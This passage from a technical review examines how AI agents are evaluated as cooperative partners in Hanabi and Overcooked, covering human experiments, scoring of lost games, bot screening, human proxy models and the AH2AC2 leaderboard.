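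The 2022 experiment avoided this by assigning partners. Each tester signed up for a session of 45 to 60 minutes and played, in random order, with one of the available human experts and two AI agents. One agent, BR-BC, is a best response to a behavioural clone, which is a model trained to predict the moves in the BoardGameArena games. The other, piKL3, also learned from those games, but it searches ahead as it plays and avoids moves that people rarely make.

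Every tester played with all three kinds of partner, so a weak tester lowers all three averages and a strong one raises them. The random order also matters, because if everyone had played with the human first, testers might have done better with the agents just from having warmed up.

The human partner in the experiment was always an expert from a well-known chat group, so the experiment did not measure how well testers play with each other. Let T be the population of testers and E the experts. The human reference score of 14.54 is J(T,E), the score when an expert stranger takes the AI's place. J(T,T), the score of two testers together, could be higher or lower, because an expert makes fewer mistakes than a typical tester but may use conventions that a beginner doesn't know. The difference between J(T,AI) and J(T,E) therefore estimates the effect of replacing an expert with the AI, and is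 weak evidence about the effect of replacing a friend of similar ability.

### Pay and hidden identities

Pay affects how hard people try and whether they stay until the end. Testers received a $40 or $80 gift card for completing the required games, whatever they scored. The experts earned money for time spent waiting and playing. The gift card gave testers a reason to finish a game that was going badly, which unpaid players on a website lack, but it gave them no extra reason to concentrate. Careless testers would lower all three averages, while careless experts would lower only the human reference score, so the experts' motivation matters more for the comparison.

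Hu and colleagues also concealed players' identities. They ran the games on their own version of the hanab.live software, gave every player a random username, and turned off chat, spectating and replays. Players could not set up their own games or invite anyone. Each agent waited before moving, because a program that always moved instantly would be easy to recognise, and it tended to wait longer when it did not clearly favour one move. The delay also stopped differences in computing time between the two agents from affecting the results.

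Hiding identities prevents people from playing differently because they know their partner is a machine. It also removes the chance to agree on what a hint means before a game, or to review the game afterwards and do better next time. A score from strangers who cannot talk is the right standard for an AI that must also play without talking or practising, but it is too low a standard for the way experienced people usually play.

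### Lost and unfinished games

The average score depends on how lost games are counted. Fukushima and colleagues report an average of 18.5 for their 425 games under strict scoring, where a lost game counts as 0, and 20.3 under partial scoring.

The scoring rule can also remove the difference between human-AI and AI-AI teams. Fukushima and colleagues analysed 2,040 games from the experiment of Eger, Martens and Alfaro Cordoba, in which 228 people played with one of three hand-written agents, and compared them with 4,900 simulated games between hand-written agents. Under strict scoring, the human-AI teams averaged 7.2 and the AI-AI teams 10.7. Under partial scoring, there was no real difference, with averages of 12.1 and 11.7. The choice of rule mattered much more for the human-AI teams because they lost all their lives in 57% of games, compared with 26% for the AI-AI teams.

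A strict average combines how often a team loses with how well it does when it survives. The mean and the standard deviation together give a rough way to separate these. Suppose that a share q of games are lost and score 0, and that the remaining games have mean m and standard deviation s. If μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all the games, then:

$$\mu=(1-q)\,m,\qquad \mu^2+\sigma^2=(1-q)(m^2+s^2)$$

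Dividing the second equation by the first gives:

$$m+\frac{s^2}{m}=\mu+\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu}$$

For the 2026 games, μ is 18.5 and σ is 9.6, so the right-hand side is about 23.5. The scores of surviving teams vary little. If s is 2, m is 23.3 and q is 21%. Even if s is 4, m is 22.8 and q is 19%. So teams on hanab.live seem to have lost about one game in five and averaged about 23 in the rest.

This helps explain why AH2AC2's average is so high. Its 1,858 released two-player games average 23.37, with a lowest score of 13. Dizdarević and colleagues score a lost game as 0, so the release contains no lost games. If people lost even 1% of their games, a random sample of that size would almost certainly include some. The full collection of 101,096 two-player games has no lost games either, with an average of 23.09 and a lowest score of 1. AH2AC2's *Data Details*, the documentation for the released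 files, lists a score for each game but gives no rule for leaving games out. The average therefore covers only teams that did not lose. If a fifth of the teams had lost, as in the 2026 sample, the average of 23.37 would fall to about 18.7, close to that sample's strict average of 18.5. The two samples from hanab.live may therefore reflect a similar standard of play.

Comparing an AI agent's average with 23.37 would be unfair to the agent if its average includes zeros. An agent that always survived and averaged 22 would look worse than the human pairs, but would probably beat them by several points under strict scoring.

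Abandoned games are harder to deal with because nobody knows how they would have ended. AH2AC2's full collection contains at least one, since its shortest two-player game lasted two actions, which is too few to lose three lives or run out of cards. Fukushima and colleagues removed abandoned games from their sample. Of the 1,475 games they could replay, 420 had stopped early because the players ended them, someone ran out of time, or the record broke off.

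Bard and colleagues feared that players quit when a perfect score is out of reach. If so, perfect scores are overrepresented among finished games. Of the 1,055 finished games, 424 (40%) were perfect, compared with 29% of all 1,475 games.

After the screen for bots, 164 games would have qualified if players had not abandoned them. Counting them all as losses would lower the strict average from 18.5 to 13.3, and counting them all as perfect scores would raise it to 20.3. Neither extreme is likely, but the range is wider than the difference between hanab.live and BoardGameArena. Experiments with paid, scheduled sessions largely avoid this problem because few participants abandon games.

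### Bots among the players

Some players on a public website may be bots. Fukushima and colleagues began with the 1,500 most recent two-player, standard-deck games that hanab.live listed on 21 February 2026, all played since 13 February. They did not select by player or score.

| Step | Games left | Accounts that played a card |
|---|---|---|
| Most recent games | 1,500 | – |
| Games the researchers' software could replay | 1,475 | 204 |
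| Finished games | 1,055 | 196 |
| No verified bot played a card | 598 | 178 |
| Moves by other suspicious accounts removed | 425 | 155 |

Verified bots had account names that matched known families of Hanabi programs, such as "will-bot" followed by a number. The researchers removed every game in which one of these accounts played a card, which was 43% of the finished games. They then checked the public history of the remaining accounts and flagged 29 of them. Eleven had played at least 90% of their games in the sample with a verified bot. Sixteen formed eight pairs with identical timing between games, which suggests that one program was running both seats. The last two were an account that wrote the version label of a known bot in its game notes and that account's only partner.

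The researchers did not flag an account just for playing thousands of games or playing quickly, since a keen person might do both. Some of the flagged accounts may still belong to people, because someone who practises mainly with bots would fit the first pattern. Loosening the screen would keep more of the most dedicated human players but also let in more programs. The final 425 games still include 11 in which a person's partner was a verified bot or a flagged account, because the researchers dropped the flagged accounts' moves but kept those of the people who played with them.

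The bots probably lowered the average score, even though strong Hanabi agents score close to 25 with their own copies. Teams lost 292 of the 1,055 finished games, or 28%. If they lost about 21% of the 425 games that passed the screen, as estimated from the mean and standard deviation, they lost about a third of the games it removed. The estimate is rough, but many of the bots, or the people who played with them, were probably not very good. Without the screen, the "human" reference score would likely have been too low and easier for an AI agent to beat.

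Participants in online studies could also ask an AI for advice. A screen for bot accounts would miss this, because a person would still be making the moves, at human speed and from a normal account. Pay that depends on the score makes asking for advice more tempting. Researchers can turn off chat within a game, as Hu and colleagues did, but they can't easily see what else a person has open at home. If many participants took advice, the human reference score would partly measure the AI, and comparing it with human-AI play would understate the difference.

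### The average and its error

These are the results of the 2022 experiment. The standard error follows each average and estimates how much that average would typically vary if the researchers repeated the experiment with other testers from the same population.

| Testers | With a human expert | With BR-BC | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (56) | 14.54 ± 1.47 | 16.73 ± 1.27 | 17.18 ± 1.28 |
| Newcomers (2) | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 10.00 ± 7.07 |
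| Beginners (17) | 9.12 ± 2.65 | 14.82 ± 2.42 | 14.47 ± 2.63 |
| Intermediate (23) | 14.57 ± 2.27 | 19.48 ± 1.64 | 18.52 ± 1.79 |
| Experts (14) | 23.14 ± 0.60 | 16.93 ± 2.41 | 19.29 ± 2.14 |

Overall, testers scored 2.64 points more with piKL3 than with a human expert. Hu and colleagues conclude that both agents outperformed the human experts. But they give a separate error for each partner, and the claim depends on the error of the difference:

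$$SE_d=\sqrt{SE_1^2+SE_2^2-2\rho\,SE_1\,SE_2}$$

Here ρ is the correlation between a tester's scores with the two partners. If ρ is zero, the standard error of the difference is 1.95 and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.2 to 6.5, so the data would be compatible with no advantage for piKL3, or even a small disadvantage. The correlation is probably positive, since good testers should do well with both partners, and this would narrow the interval. The interval would exclude zero only if ρ were about 0.55 or more. The matched design may well support the claim, but the published averages and errors are not enough to confirm it.

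The result is reversed among the experts, who averaged 23.14 with another expert and 19.29 with piKL3, a difference of 3.85 points. Assuming no correlation, the standard error is 2.22 and the interval runs from about −0.5 to 8.2, so this result isn't secure either. The evidence against BR-BC is stronger, since experts scored 6.21 points less with it than with a human expert, about two and a half standard errors.

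The clearest finding is that the effect of the partner depends on the tester's skill. The 42 testers who did not call themselves experts averaged 11.67 with a human expert and 16.48 with piKL3, a gain of 4.8 points, while self-described experts scored 3.9 points lower with piKL3. The difference between these two effects is 8.7 points, with a standard error of about 3.2. This is about 2.7 standard errors, more than for either comparison alone. However, the groups are small, and testers labeled their own skill.

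The overall result therefore depends on the mix of testers. In the experiment, 25% of testers were experts, and piKL3 was ahead by 2.64 points. If each group's averages stayed the same but the share of experts rose to about 55%, piKL3 would be level with the human experts, and above that share it would be behind. The claim that the agent "outperforms human experts" as a partner depends partly on which forums the researchers recruited testers from.

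Hu and colleagues suggest two reasons for the pattern. First, experts can predict each other better because their community has settled on a few well-known sets of conventions. Second, the agents learned from games on BoardGameArena, which has fewer experts, so their training data is closer to how the other testers play.

Lost games seem to account for nearly all of the difference between partners. The calculation used for the hanab.live scores suggests that testers lost about 20 of their 56 games with human experts and about 13 with piKL3, and averaged about 22.5 with either in the games they survived. The 14 experts lost no games with human experts and averaged 23.14. Their reported mean and standard error with piKL3 fit two lost games and a similar average of 22.5 in the other twelve. Those two losses may explain most of the agent's shortfall among experts, and the result could easily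 have been different with another 14 people. Under partial scoring, the differences between partners would probably be smaller.

Strict scores vary so much that a reliable comparison needs many people. With this spread, an experiment would need about 240 testers to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2.64 points at the usual 5% level if the correlation were zero, and fewer if it were positive. Hu and colleagues explain that it was hard to collect more games because they had difficulty finding enough people with good intentions and organising anonymous matches between people.

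In the table of reference scores, the recruited testers' average of 14.54 is only 1.3 points below the BoardGameArena average. That is less than one standard error, so the difference may be due to chance. The expert testers' 23.14 is close to AH2AC2's 23.37 because neither average includes lost games. The experts lost none of their 14 games, while AH2AC2's data leave lost games out.

Even in a large online sample, the average score can be less certain when the same people play many games. Treating the 425 hanab.live games as independent gives a standard error of about 0.47 for the average of 18.5, but those games involve only 155 accounts, and many people appear repeatedly. For a different statistic from the same games, Fukushima and colleagues found that the confidence interval almost doubled in width when they allowed for repeated players, and was about 3.6 times as wide when they grouped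 players linked by any chain of shared games. The interval for the average score may widen similarly.

A few active players can also dominate an average. In the games from Eger and colleagues' experiment, two of the 228 participants played 53% of all the cards played by humans, while the median participant played two games. An average over games therefore mostly describes those two people. Averaging each person's games first and then averaging over people gives everyone equal weight, which is usually closer to what "a typical human partner" means.

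### Repeated games with experts

Hu and colleagues expected piKL3 to do better than BR-BC with strong players, so they ran a second experiment with experts. Each expert played up to 20 games, alternating between the two agents, with the first chosen at random. This time the players knew which agent they were playing with. They earned $0.60 per point, so a perfect game paid $15 and a lost game paid nothing.

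| | With BR-BC | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 111 | 113 |
| Mean score | 21.21 ± 0.59 | 22.23 ± 0.52 |
| Perfect games | 22.5% ± 4.0 | 31.9% ± 4.4 |

The researchers report p-values of 0.097 for the scores and 0.058 for the perfect games, and call both "strongly suggestive". These values match a one-sided test, which tests only for an advantage for piKL3. A two-sided test on the same figures would give about 0.19 and 0.11. The standard errors also appear to treat all the games as independent, although each expert played several. piKL3 may well be better with experts, but the evidence is modest.

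This experiment had no human partners, so it produced no human reference score. Its average of 22.23 with piKL3 can't be fairly compared with the 23.14 that experts reached together in the first experiment, so it doesn't show that piKL3 is almost as good a partner as a human expert. The average with piKL3 was about three points higher than the 19.29 that experts reached with it in the first experiment, and the average with BR-BC was more than four points higher. Between the two experiments, the researchers changed the participants, the pay, the number of games and what the players knew about their partner, and any of these changes could have raised the scores. A fair comparison would also give pairs of human experts about ten games together and pay them by the point, and their average might then also rise above 23.14.

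## Can a model trained on human games replace a human test partner?

Testing an agent with people is slow and hard to repeat. In Hu and colleagues' 2022 experiment, a session of 45 to 60 minutes was enough for three games of Hanabi, so 1,000 games with one agent would take more than 300 sessions. Another laboratory would have to repeat the test with different people. A human proxy, an AI agent trained on recorded human games, can play as many games as a researcher needs and plays the same way for every laboratory.

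A proxy is useful if agents that do well with it also do well with people. Let P be the proxy and H the population of people it stands for. The proxy's error for an agent x is:

$$e(x)=J(x,P)-J(x,H)$$

When a researcher compares two agents, x and y, by their scores with the proxy, the result is:

$$J(x,P)-J(y,P)=\big[J(x,H)-J(y,H)\big]+\big[e(x)-e(y)\big]$$

If the proxy inflates every agent's score by two points, the errors cancel when the agents are compared. They don't cancel if the proxy suits one kind of agent better than another. This is a real risk because researchers often train an agent on the same kind of data, and with the same kind of model, as the proxy that tests it.

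### Overcooked: half of the games for training, half for testing

Most later work follows the approach of Carroll and colleagues, who recorded pairs of workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, playing their five Overcooked kitchens. They dropped unfinished recordings and those with a score below roughly what one person could reach alone, which left 12 to 17 recordings per kitchen, each about 1,200 time steps long.

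They randomly split each kitchen's recordings into two groups and used behavioural cloning to train a small network on each group to predict a person's next move. One network, the clone, was available for training agents. They kept the other, the proxy, for testing.

The proxy was partly a product of the researchers' choices. The networks received 64 hand-picked features, such as the distance to the nearest onion, because there was too little data to learn from the whole kitchen. They sometimes got stuck, for instance by walking into each other, so the researchers added a rule that made them move at random after three time steps in one place. The researchers also trained five versions of each network and picked one clone and one proxy by hand. They chose a proxy that scored slightly higher than the clone because they expected real people to play a little better than a copy of them.

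The team then trained an agent as a best response to the clone. It began in self-play, and the clone gradually took over as its partner. Agents that trained with a competent clone from the start often let the clone do the work and never learned to cook well. For comparison, the researchers trained a "gold standard" agent with the proxy itself, which approximates the highest score that any agent could reach with this partner:

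$$J^{*}(P)=\max_x J(x,P)$$

Unlike the gold standard, an ordinary agent has no access to its test partner, so the gap between the gold standard and the best response shows how much the best response loses because the clone differs from the proxy.

Agents trained by self-play scored very well with their own copies but struggled to match even the clone's score when paired with the proxy. The same was true of agents from population-based training, in which several agents train together and copies of the best replace the worst. The best response to the clone did much better with the proxy than either and came closer to the gold standard.

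An agent that planned its moves ahead did less well. The planner did well with the proxy when it was given the proxy's exact model, in both of the kitchens where the team could run it. It did much worse when it was given the clone's model instead, because the planner and the proxy often got stuck in loops. Both models were trained on games from the same pool of players, but the planner relied on details of the clone that did not hold for the proxy. The loops occurred partly because the researchers had removed all randomness from the models to keep the planning manageable.

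Carroll and colleagues also recruited 60 people from Mechanical Turk. Each played all five kitchens with one of three agents: the self-play agent, the population-trained agent or the best response.

| Kitchen | What it demands | Clones playing together | Best response with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Not colliding in a small space | About as good as an average human pair | Ahead of the other agents and of human pairs |
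| Asymmetric Advantages | Choosing the job that suits one's position | About as good as an average human pair | Ahead of the other agents, and of human pairs in one of the two seats |
| Coordination Ring | Agreeing on a direction of travel | About as good as an average human pair | Ahead of the other agents and of human pairs |
| Forced Coordination | Passing items, since neither cook can serve alone | Well below an average human pair | About level with the better of the other agents |
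| Counter Circuit | Passing onions over a counter | Well below an average human pair | About level with the better of the other agents |

With human partners, the best response still led the other agents overall, but by less than with the proxy. That is, e(x) was larger for the best response than for the self-play agent. Carroll and colleagues offer two explanations. The clone was probably closer to the proxy than to a real person, which made the proxy test too easy for an agent trained on the clone. People also learn during a game how to work around a partner that doesn't adapt, which the proxy cannot do, and this helps self-play agents most because they behave most unusually. Both explanations imply that a proxy test favours agents trained on human data.

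The comparison with people also has weaknesses. The researchers removed 41 games, out of at most 300, because the participant did nothing, stopped early, or got in the agent's way instead of cooking. They suspect that some participants, who knew they were playing with an AI, wanted to see what would break it. With those games included, the difference between the best response and the self-play agent is not significant (p = 0.06 instead of 0.01). The researchers also improved the training settings after the user study and reran only the simulations, so the agents in the two tests differed slightly. This difference may explain some of the gap between the proxy's results and people's.

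### A partner trained without human games

Another possible reason the best response did well is that a clone behaves more erratically than a self-play agent, so training with one exposes the agent to more situations. This might help even if the clone were nothing like a person. Carroll and colleagues thought this explanation unlikely but could not rule it out. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) tested a method that provides this variety without using human data.

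Fictitious Co-Play (FCP) first trains 32 agents by self-play, each from a different random seed, and saves three versions of each: untrained, halfway to its final score, and fully trained. It then trains one new agent as a best response to all 96 versions. The different seeds produce partners with different habits, such as passing on the left or on the right, and the earlier versions are less skilled partners. The partners stay fixed, so the new agent has to adapt to them.

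The team recorded five human games per kitchen and used half of the data for a clone and half for a proxy. They also tested with self-play agents of varying skill that FCP had not met, and with untrained agents. These are the average numbers of soups that each team delivered in 540 time steps:

| Test partner | FCP | FCP without the earlier versions |
|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Self-play agents of varying skill | 11.2 | 6.9 |
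| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

With the human proxy, FCP scored higher than the best response to the clone, which had the advantage of training on similar data. Then 114 people recruited through Prolific each played 20 one-minute games with a mixture of agents. FCP scored highest (p < 0.001 against every other method), and participants preferred it as a partner. FCP also scored higher than the version trained without less skilled partners, and the best response to the clone scored higher than the self-play agent. Tests with the proxy had predicted all of these results.

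This is the best evidence that a proxy can stand in for people, but it is weaker than it looks. FCP ranked first with all three kinds of test partner, including the two made without human data, so a researcher who had tested only with those two would have picked the same winner. The experiment shows that a robust agent does well with nearly any partner, but not that a proxy made from human games adds information.

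FCP delivered 8.6 soups with untrained partners, about four fifths of its score with the human proxy, which also suggests that it did much of the work itself. One cook can serve soup alone in four of the five kitchens, so an agent can score well in Overcooked by being competent and staying out of its partner's way. This doesn't work in Hanabi, because a player who ignores her partner's hints knows almost nothing about her own cards.

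### How the Hanabi proxies learn

The AH2AC2 proxies are the most ambitious attempt so far to replace human partners in a test. Dizdarević and colleagues had far more data than the Overcooked researchers, with nearly 148,000 games from hanab.live, all by players who follow the H-Group conventions. They set aside 858 two-player games and 221 three-player games for choosing between models, and the same numbers for a final test.

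They began with behavioural cloning. They split each game into one sequence of observations and moves per player, and trained a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of the game so far, to predict the player's next move. During training they shuffled the colours, since a strategy for red cards should work equally well for blue ones. After each pass through the data, they had the network play 5,000 games with a copy of itself, and kept the version with the highest average score, which was not necessarily the one that predicted people's moves best.

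The clones were fragile because one wrong move can lead to a position that no person in the data ever reached, and the clone then has nothing to imitate. The two-player clones lost 11% and 18% of their games, although their training data contained no lost games. The three-player clones were trained on less than half as much data and lost most of their games.

The researchers then improved the clones with reinforcement learning, while penalising them for moving away from human play. For a player's history of observations and moves τ, the loss that training tries to reduce is:

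$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}^{\text{RL}}(\theta)+\lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi^{BC}(\cdot\mid\tau)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid\tau)\right)$$

Here π^BC is the clone, which stays fixed, and π_θ is the proxy, which starts as a copy of it. The first term falls as the proxy scores more points in self-play. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the proxy's choices have moved from the clone's:

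$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_a p(a)\,\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

Suppose that in some position the clone hints 70% of the time and discards 30%. If the proxy hints 90% of the time and discards 10%, the divergence is 0.15. If it hints only 30% of the time and discards 70%, the divergence is 0.34. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the divergence matters compared with winning. The two-player proxies used 0.3 and 0.2, and the three-player proxies used 0.1 and 0.15.

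| Proxy | Average score, clone | Average score, proxy | Games lost, clone | Games lost, proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two players, A | 19.6 | 22.55 | 11.4% | 0.10% |
| Two players, B | 19.0 | 22.97 | 17.7% | 0.04% |
| Three players, A | 5.2 | 20.88 | 75.8% | 0.34% |
| Three players, B | 7.3 | 21.21 | 66.0% | 0.20% |

All of these are self-play scores, with the same network in every seat. The two-player proxies lose at most one game in a thousand, while teams in the 2026 sample from hanab.live probably lost about one in five. The training data contained only games that the players survived, and the reinforcement learning then removed most of the clones' own blunders. An agent that could not cope with a partner's mistakes would therefore do better with the proxies than with the people on the site.

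Another weakness of the penalty is that it compares the proxy with the clone in every position that comes up in self-play, including positions far from anything in the human games. In those positions, a proxy that stays close to the clone may not play like people.

### What the validation tests can show

Dizdarević and colleagues checked in several ways that the proxies still play like people. First they paired each proxy with the clones, which would not understand a proxy that had invented its own code during reinforcement learning. These teams scored well above teams made up only of clones. In one three-player test, a clone that averaged 7.19 with copies of itself averaged 18.92 with two proxies. With three players, however, the averages were well below the medians, especially for teams of two clones and one proxy, whose median was 17 or higher in every combination. This suggests that many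 games still scored 0.

The test is informative because an agent can fail it. When the researchers repeated the training without the penalty (λ = 0), the resulting three-player agent averaged only 3.99 with its copies and 6.93 with the proxies. But the test compares the proxy with the clone, the model it started from and that the penalty kept it close to. Passing shows that the proxy has not drifted from the clone. If the clone learned a human convention incorrectly, the proxy could make the same mistake and the two would still cooperate well.

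Another check tested how well the proxies predicted people's moves in the games held back for the final test. The two-player proxies' first choice matched the person's move 63% of the time, compared with 66% and 71% for their clones, and the person's move was among the proxy's top two choices 82% of the time. The three-player proxies matched 43% and 44% of moves.

It is hard to say whether 63% is good, because two people in the same position would often choose differently, and nobody has measured how often. In a typical two-player game of 66 moves, a proxy's first choice would differ from the person's about 24 times. Many of those differences must be harmless, but a few could be on the moves that matter most. The test also checks the proxy one move at a time in positions that people reached, so it doesn't measure how the proxy plays in positions that its own moves create.

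An experiment with different values of λ shows a tradeoff between predicting human moves and playing well. The two-player agents all started from the same clone, which predicted 67.4% of human moves in the final test and averaged 19.53 in self-play. The last two columns show counts of results in 5,000 self-play games.

| λ | Human moves predicted | Games lost | Perfect games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.7% | 0 | 143 |
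| 0.01 | 43.3% | 0 | 247 |
| 0.08 | 57.1% | 0 | 1,351 |
| 0.13 | 60.5% | 0 | 1,599 |
| 0.20 | 63.4% | 0 | 1,821 |
| 0.30 | 65.6% | 3 | 1,564 |
| 0.50 | 66.3% | 21 | 1,280 |
| 0.70 | 66.8% | 113 | 1,166 |

With no penalty, the agent never lost when playing with a copy of itself, but it predicted only a third of human moves and cooperated poorly with the clone. A small penalty fixed most of these problems. With penalties above 0.2, agents predicted human moves slightly better but lost more games. No setting produces an agent that both predicts people well and loses as often as they do, because the games used to train the clone contain no examples of how people lose.

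The last numerical check compared two measures of style over 50,000 self-play games. Information per play measures how much a player knew about each card she played, from 0 if she knew neither its colour nor its rank to 1 if she knew both. Communicativeness is how often a player gives a hint, as a share of the turns when a hint is available.

| | Information per play | Communicativeness |
|---|---|---|
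| People, two players | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Two-player proxies | 0.43 and 0.44 | 0.45 and 0.48 |
| People, three players | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Three-player proxies | 0.44 and 0.44 | 0.47 and 0.46 |

The proxies' figures are close to those of human players, but the human figures for two-player and three-player games are about as close to each other as they are to the proxies' figures. These measures therefore might not distinguish the proxies from an agent with quite different habits. The comparison includes no agent known to play unlike people, so it's unclear what a bad result would look like.

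The researchers also went through one proxy game move by move and judged that 58 of its 66 moves followed the H-Group conventions. They describe the mistakes, such as applying a real convention where it didn't fit, as human-like. But in the same game, one player went three turns without playing a blue 3 that its partner had already marked as playable. An experienced H-Group player who didn't know the source of the game would be a better judge than the researchers of whether that looks human.

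All of these checks use the same collection of games, so none can reveal a fault in that collection. The proxies represent H-Group players who finished their games without losing, and they would pass every check even if they represented other players poorly.

### Conventions that a clone can lose

An average can also hide the loss of a rare skill, as Fukushima and Puphal found when they trained their own clone on 1,700 of the released AH2AC2 games. They compared how often a played card fails with how often it would be expected to fail if the player knew only the literal meaning of the hints. Players who share conventions fail much less often than this literal prediction.

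The clone had learned the most common convention, that a colour hint on a newly drawn card means "play it now". On these plays its failure rate was about 60 percentage points below the literal prediction, similar to that of a strong AI agent in the same situation. It had not learned to use hints about one card that signal something about another. One example is what H-Group players call a finesse, where a hint about one card tells the partner to play another from an agreed position in her hand. When people played an unhinted card right after a colour hint to another card, they failed only 5.7% of the time, against a literal prediction of 69.6%. After colour hints to another card in general, people beat the literal prediction by 61 points, while the clone did about 6 points worse than the prediction, a difference within the margin of error.

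Fukushima and Puphal trained a second clone the same way on an AI agent's games, and it kept most of that agent's conventions. They conclude that the human clone lost the finesse because it is rare. Plays of unhinted cards, which include most finesses, make up less than 2% of plays in the released games.

The choice of test partner may also explain the result. The human clone lost every game with its own copy, so the researchers paired it with the AI agent, which hardly ever uses finesses. A skilled person who read a finesse into this agent's hints would also fail. The control clone doesn't rule this out, because it learned from an agent that rarely makes such plays. A test with a human partner, or with recorded positions in which a real finesse had just happened, would separate the two explanations.

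The result also doesn't directly apply to the AH2AC2 proxies, which learned from about 60 times as many two-player games and then trained further. In Fukushima and Puphal's experiments, clones of the AI agent resembled it more closely as the number of games rose from 1,858 to 20,000. The proxies may well have kept the finesse. Dizdarević and colleagues could test this more sharply by applying the same measure to proxy games than by using average information per play.

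### The challenge and its leaderboard

To keep the proxies private, Dizdarević and colleagues run them on their own server. A team registers its evaluation in advance and receives a private key that is good for one run of 1,000 games for each number of players. The server rotates the agent through the seats and sends it only what a player in that seat could see. According to the AH2AC2 announcement, the results go on the leaderboard automatically, so a team can't drop a bad run. An optional second part scores how well the agent predicts human moves in the unreleased test games.

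These are the two-player results with which the leaderboard opened in 2025. Lower prediction loss is better.

| Agent | How it learned | Mean | Median | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning (OBL) | Self-play that discourages private codes; no human games | 21.04 | 22 | 1.33 |
| Best response to a clone | Clone of the released games | 19.41 | 20 | 10.82 |
| FCP | 36 self-play agents, four versions of each | 14.01 | 16 | 3.52 |
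| Other-play | Self-play with relabelled colours | 13.91 | 19 | 7.81 |
| Clone plus regularised RL | Released games, same method as the proxies | 12.76 | 15 | 0.96 |
| Self-play | No human games | 10.16 | 14 | 12.60 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with H-Group conventions in the prompt | Language model, no Hanabi training | 9.91 | 0 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1, basic prompt | Language model, no Hanabi training | 5.43 | 0 | – |
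| Clone alone | Released games | 2.12 | 0 | 0.86 |
| *Best response to a clone of all the games* | *Full private data* | *22.59* | *23* | *5.00* |
| *Human proxies* | *Full private data* | *22.76* | *23* | *0.54* |

The last two rows are reference points without the limit on data. The proxies' 22.76 is the average of their two self-play scores, so it is not a human reference score and does not measure what people would score with a proxy. The best response to the full clone corresponds to Carroll and colleagues' gold standard, and its score sets the practical ceiling with these partners at about 22.6.

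OBL is only about 1.5 points below that ceiling, although it has never learned from a human game. If proxies favour agents trained on human data, as they seemed to in Overcooked, OBL's lead over the best response may be even larger with real people. Luck with the cards can't explain the lead of 1.63 points, because scores lie between 0 and 25 and the standard error of either average over 1,000 games can't be more than about 0.33. But that error covers only variation from the shuffles. The games involve just two partners, trained on the same data and able to play well with each other, while a test with 1,000 people would also include differences in how people play.

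Dizdarević and colleagues partly answer this objection. Players combine the techniques in the H-Group conventions differently, so the data include many styles, and a proxy's memory lets it respond to its partner's earlier moves in the game. But a network trained on everyone's moves learns to play something like an average player, and an agent that plays well with this average player may still do badly with particular people.

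The clone of the released games predicted human moves better than any other entry but had the lowest score, while the best response to a clone was among the worst predictors and had the second-highest score. An agent can therefore cooperate well with human-like partners without playing like a person, and one that copies people closely can play very badly once its own errors affect the game. This also weakens move prediction as evidence about the proxies, since it doesn't show how a model plays when its moves influence what happens next.

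FCP did poorly in Hanabi, scoring about 7 points below OBL. Strouse and colleagues had warned that more complex games might need an unrealistic number of training partners. In Overcooked, a varied set of partners covers most of what a person might do. But in Hanabi, a pool of 144 self-play partners contains many private conventions, and probably none of them resembles the H-Group's. Dizdarević and colleagues trained only one FCP agent because of the compute required, so another run could have done somewhat better or worse.

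The language-model results are the least certain because DeepSeek-R1 played only 100 games per condition. Describing the H-Group conventions in the prompt raised its two-player average by 4.5 points, which is probably too much to be chance. The median was still 0, so it lost at least half of its games, but it played decently with these partners in the rest, where it must have averaged at least 19.8. With three players it averaged 14.62 and 14.38, while the best trained agent scored 14.03, though OBL had no three-player version.

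In the more recent *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), the best language models for each number of players reached about the bottom quartile of 80,699 human games recorded on the website BoardGameGeek, and stayed below the median. The best model for two players was OpenAI's o3. These scores come from self-play, so they are weak evidence of how well the models play with people. Both o3 and DeepSeek-R1 have had several successors. The AH2AC2 documentation points to a public leaderboard that is still open to new entries, and 1,000 registered games by a current model would be much stronger evidence than either of these results.

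### Checking the proxies with people

Dizdarević and colleagues acknowledge that ultimately validating their proxies requires people to play with them, and leave this to future work. Nobody appears to have published such a test yet. An earlier result offers weak support for the proxies. In Hu and colleagues' 2020 test with board game players, other-play beat self-play, and it also scores higher with the proxies, at 13.91 against 10.16. But the two evaluations used different agents, players and scoring rules.

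*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) shows what a proper test might look like. In one of its studies, 94 people each played six rounds of Hanabi, two with another person and two with each of two artificial agents, so each participant's results with different partners could be compared. The rounds with a human partner came either before or after the rounds with both agents. The study aimed to develop questionnaires about cooperation and used no proxies, but a researcher could replace one of the agents with a proxy and hide from participants which partner was which.

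Such an experiment could test whether people score the same with the proxy as with each other, but it would take many games. Scores on hanab.live have a standard deviation of 9.6 under strict scoring. If scores with the proxy varied as much, estimating the difference to within one point either way would take about 700 people, each playing one game with each kind of partner. The experiment would need fewer people if the same people tended to score well with both.

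Testing whether the proxies rank agents correctly would take less human testing, at least where the gaps between agents are large. OBL leads other-play by 7.1 points on the leaderboard. If the gap is about that size when the agents play with people, a test in which about 30 people each play one game with each agent would have an 80% chance of detecting it. The test would be needed only once for each group of players the proxies are meant to represent, and a failure would show that the proxies favour some kinds of agent over others.

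## Do people cooperate as well with an AI as with each other?

In Hanabi or Overcooked, a person gains nothing by letting the team down, so a low score with an AI partner usually comes from a mistake or a misunderstanding. In a mixed-motive game, a person can understand the AI perfectly and still decide to defect, so the result depends on both how the AI plays and how people choose to treat a machine.

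### S#, an algorithm that sends messages

Crandall and colleagues first tested 25 algorithms against each other in 144 kinds of two-player game. S++, the program from the 2014 experiment, was the only one near the top on all six measures, in games of 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds. But it had reached mutual cooperation with human partners in fewer than 30% of rounds.

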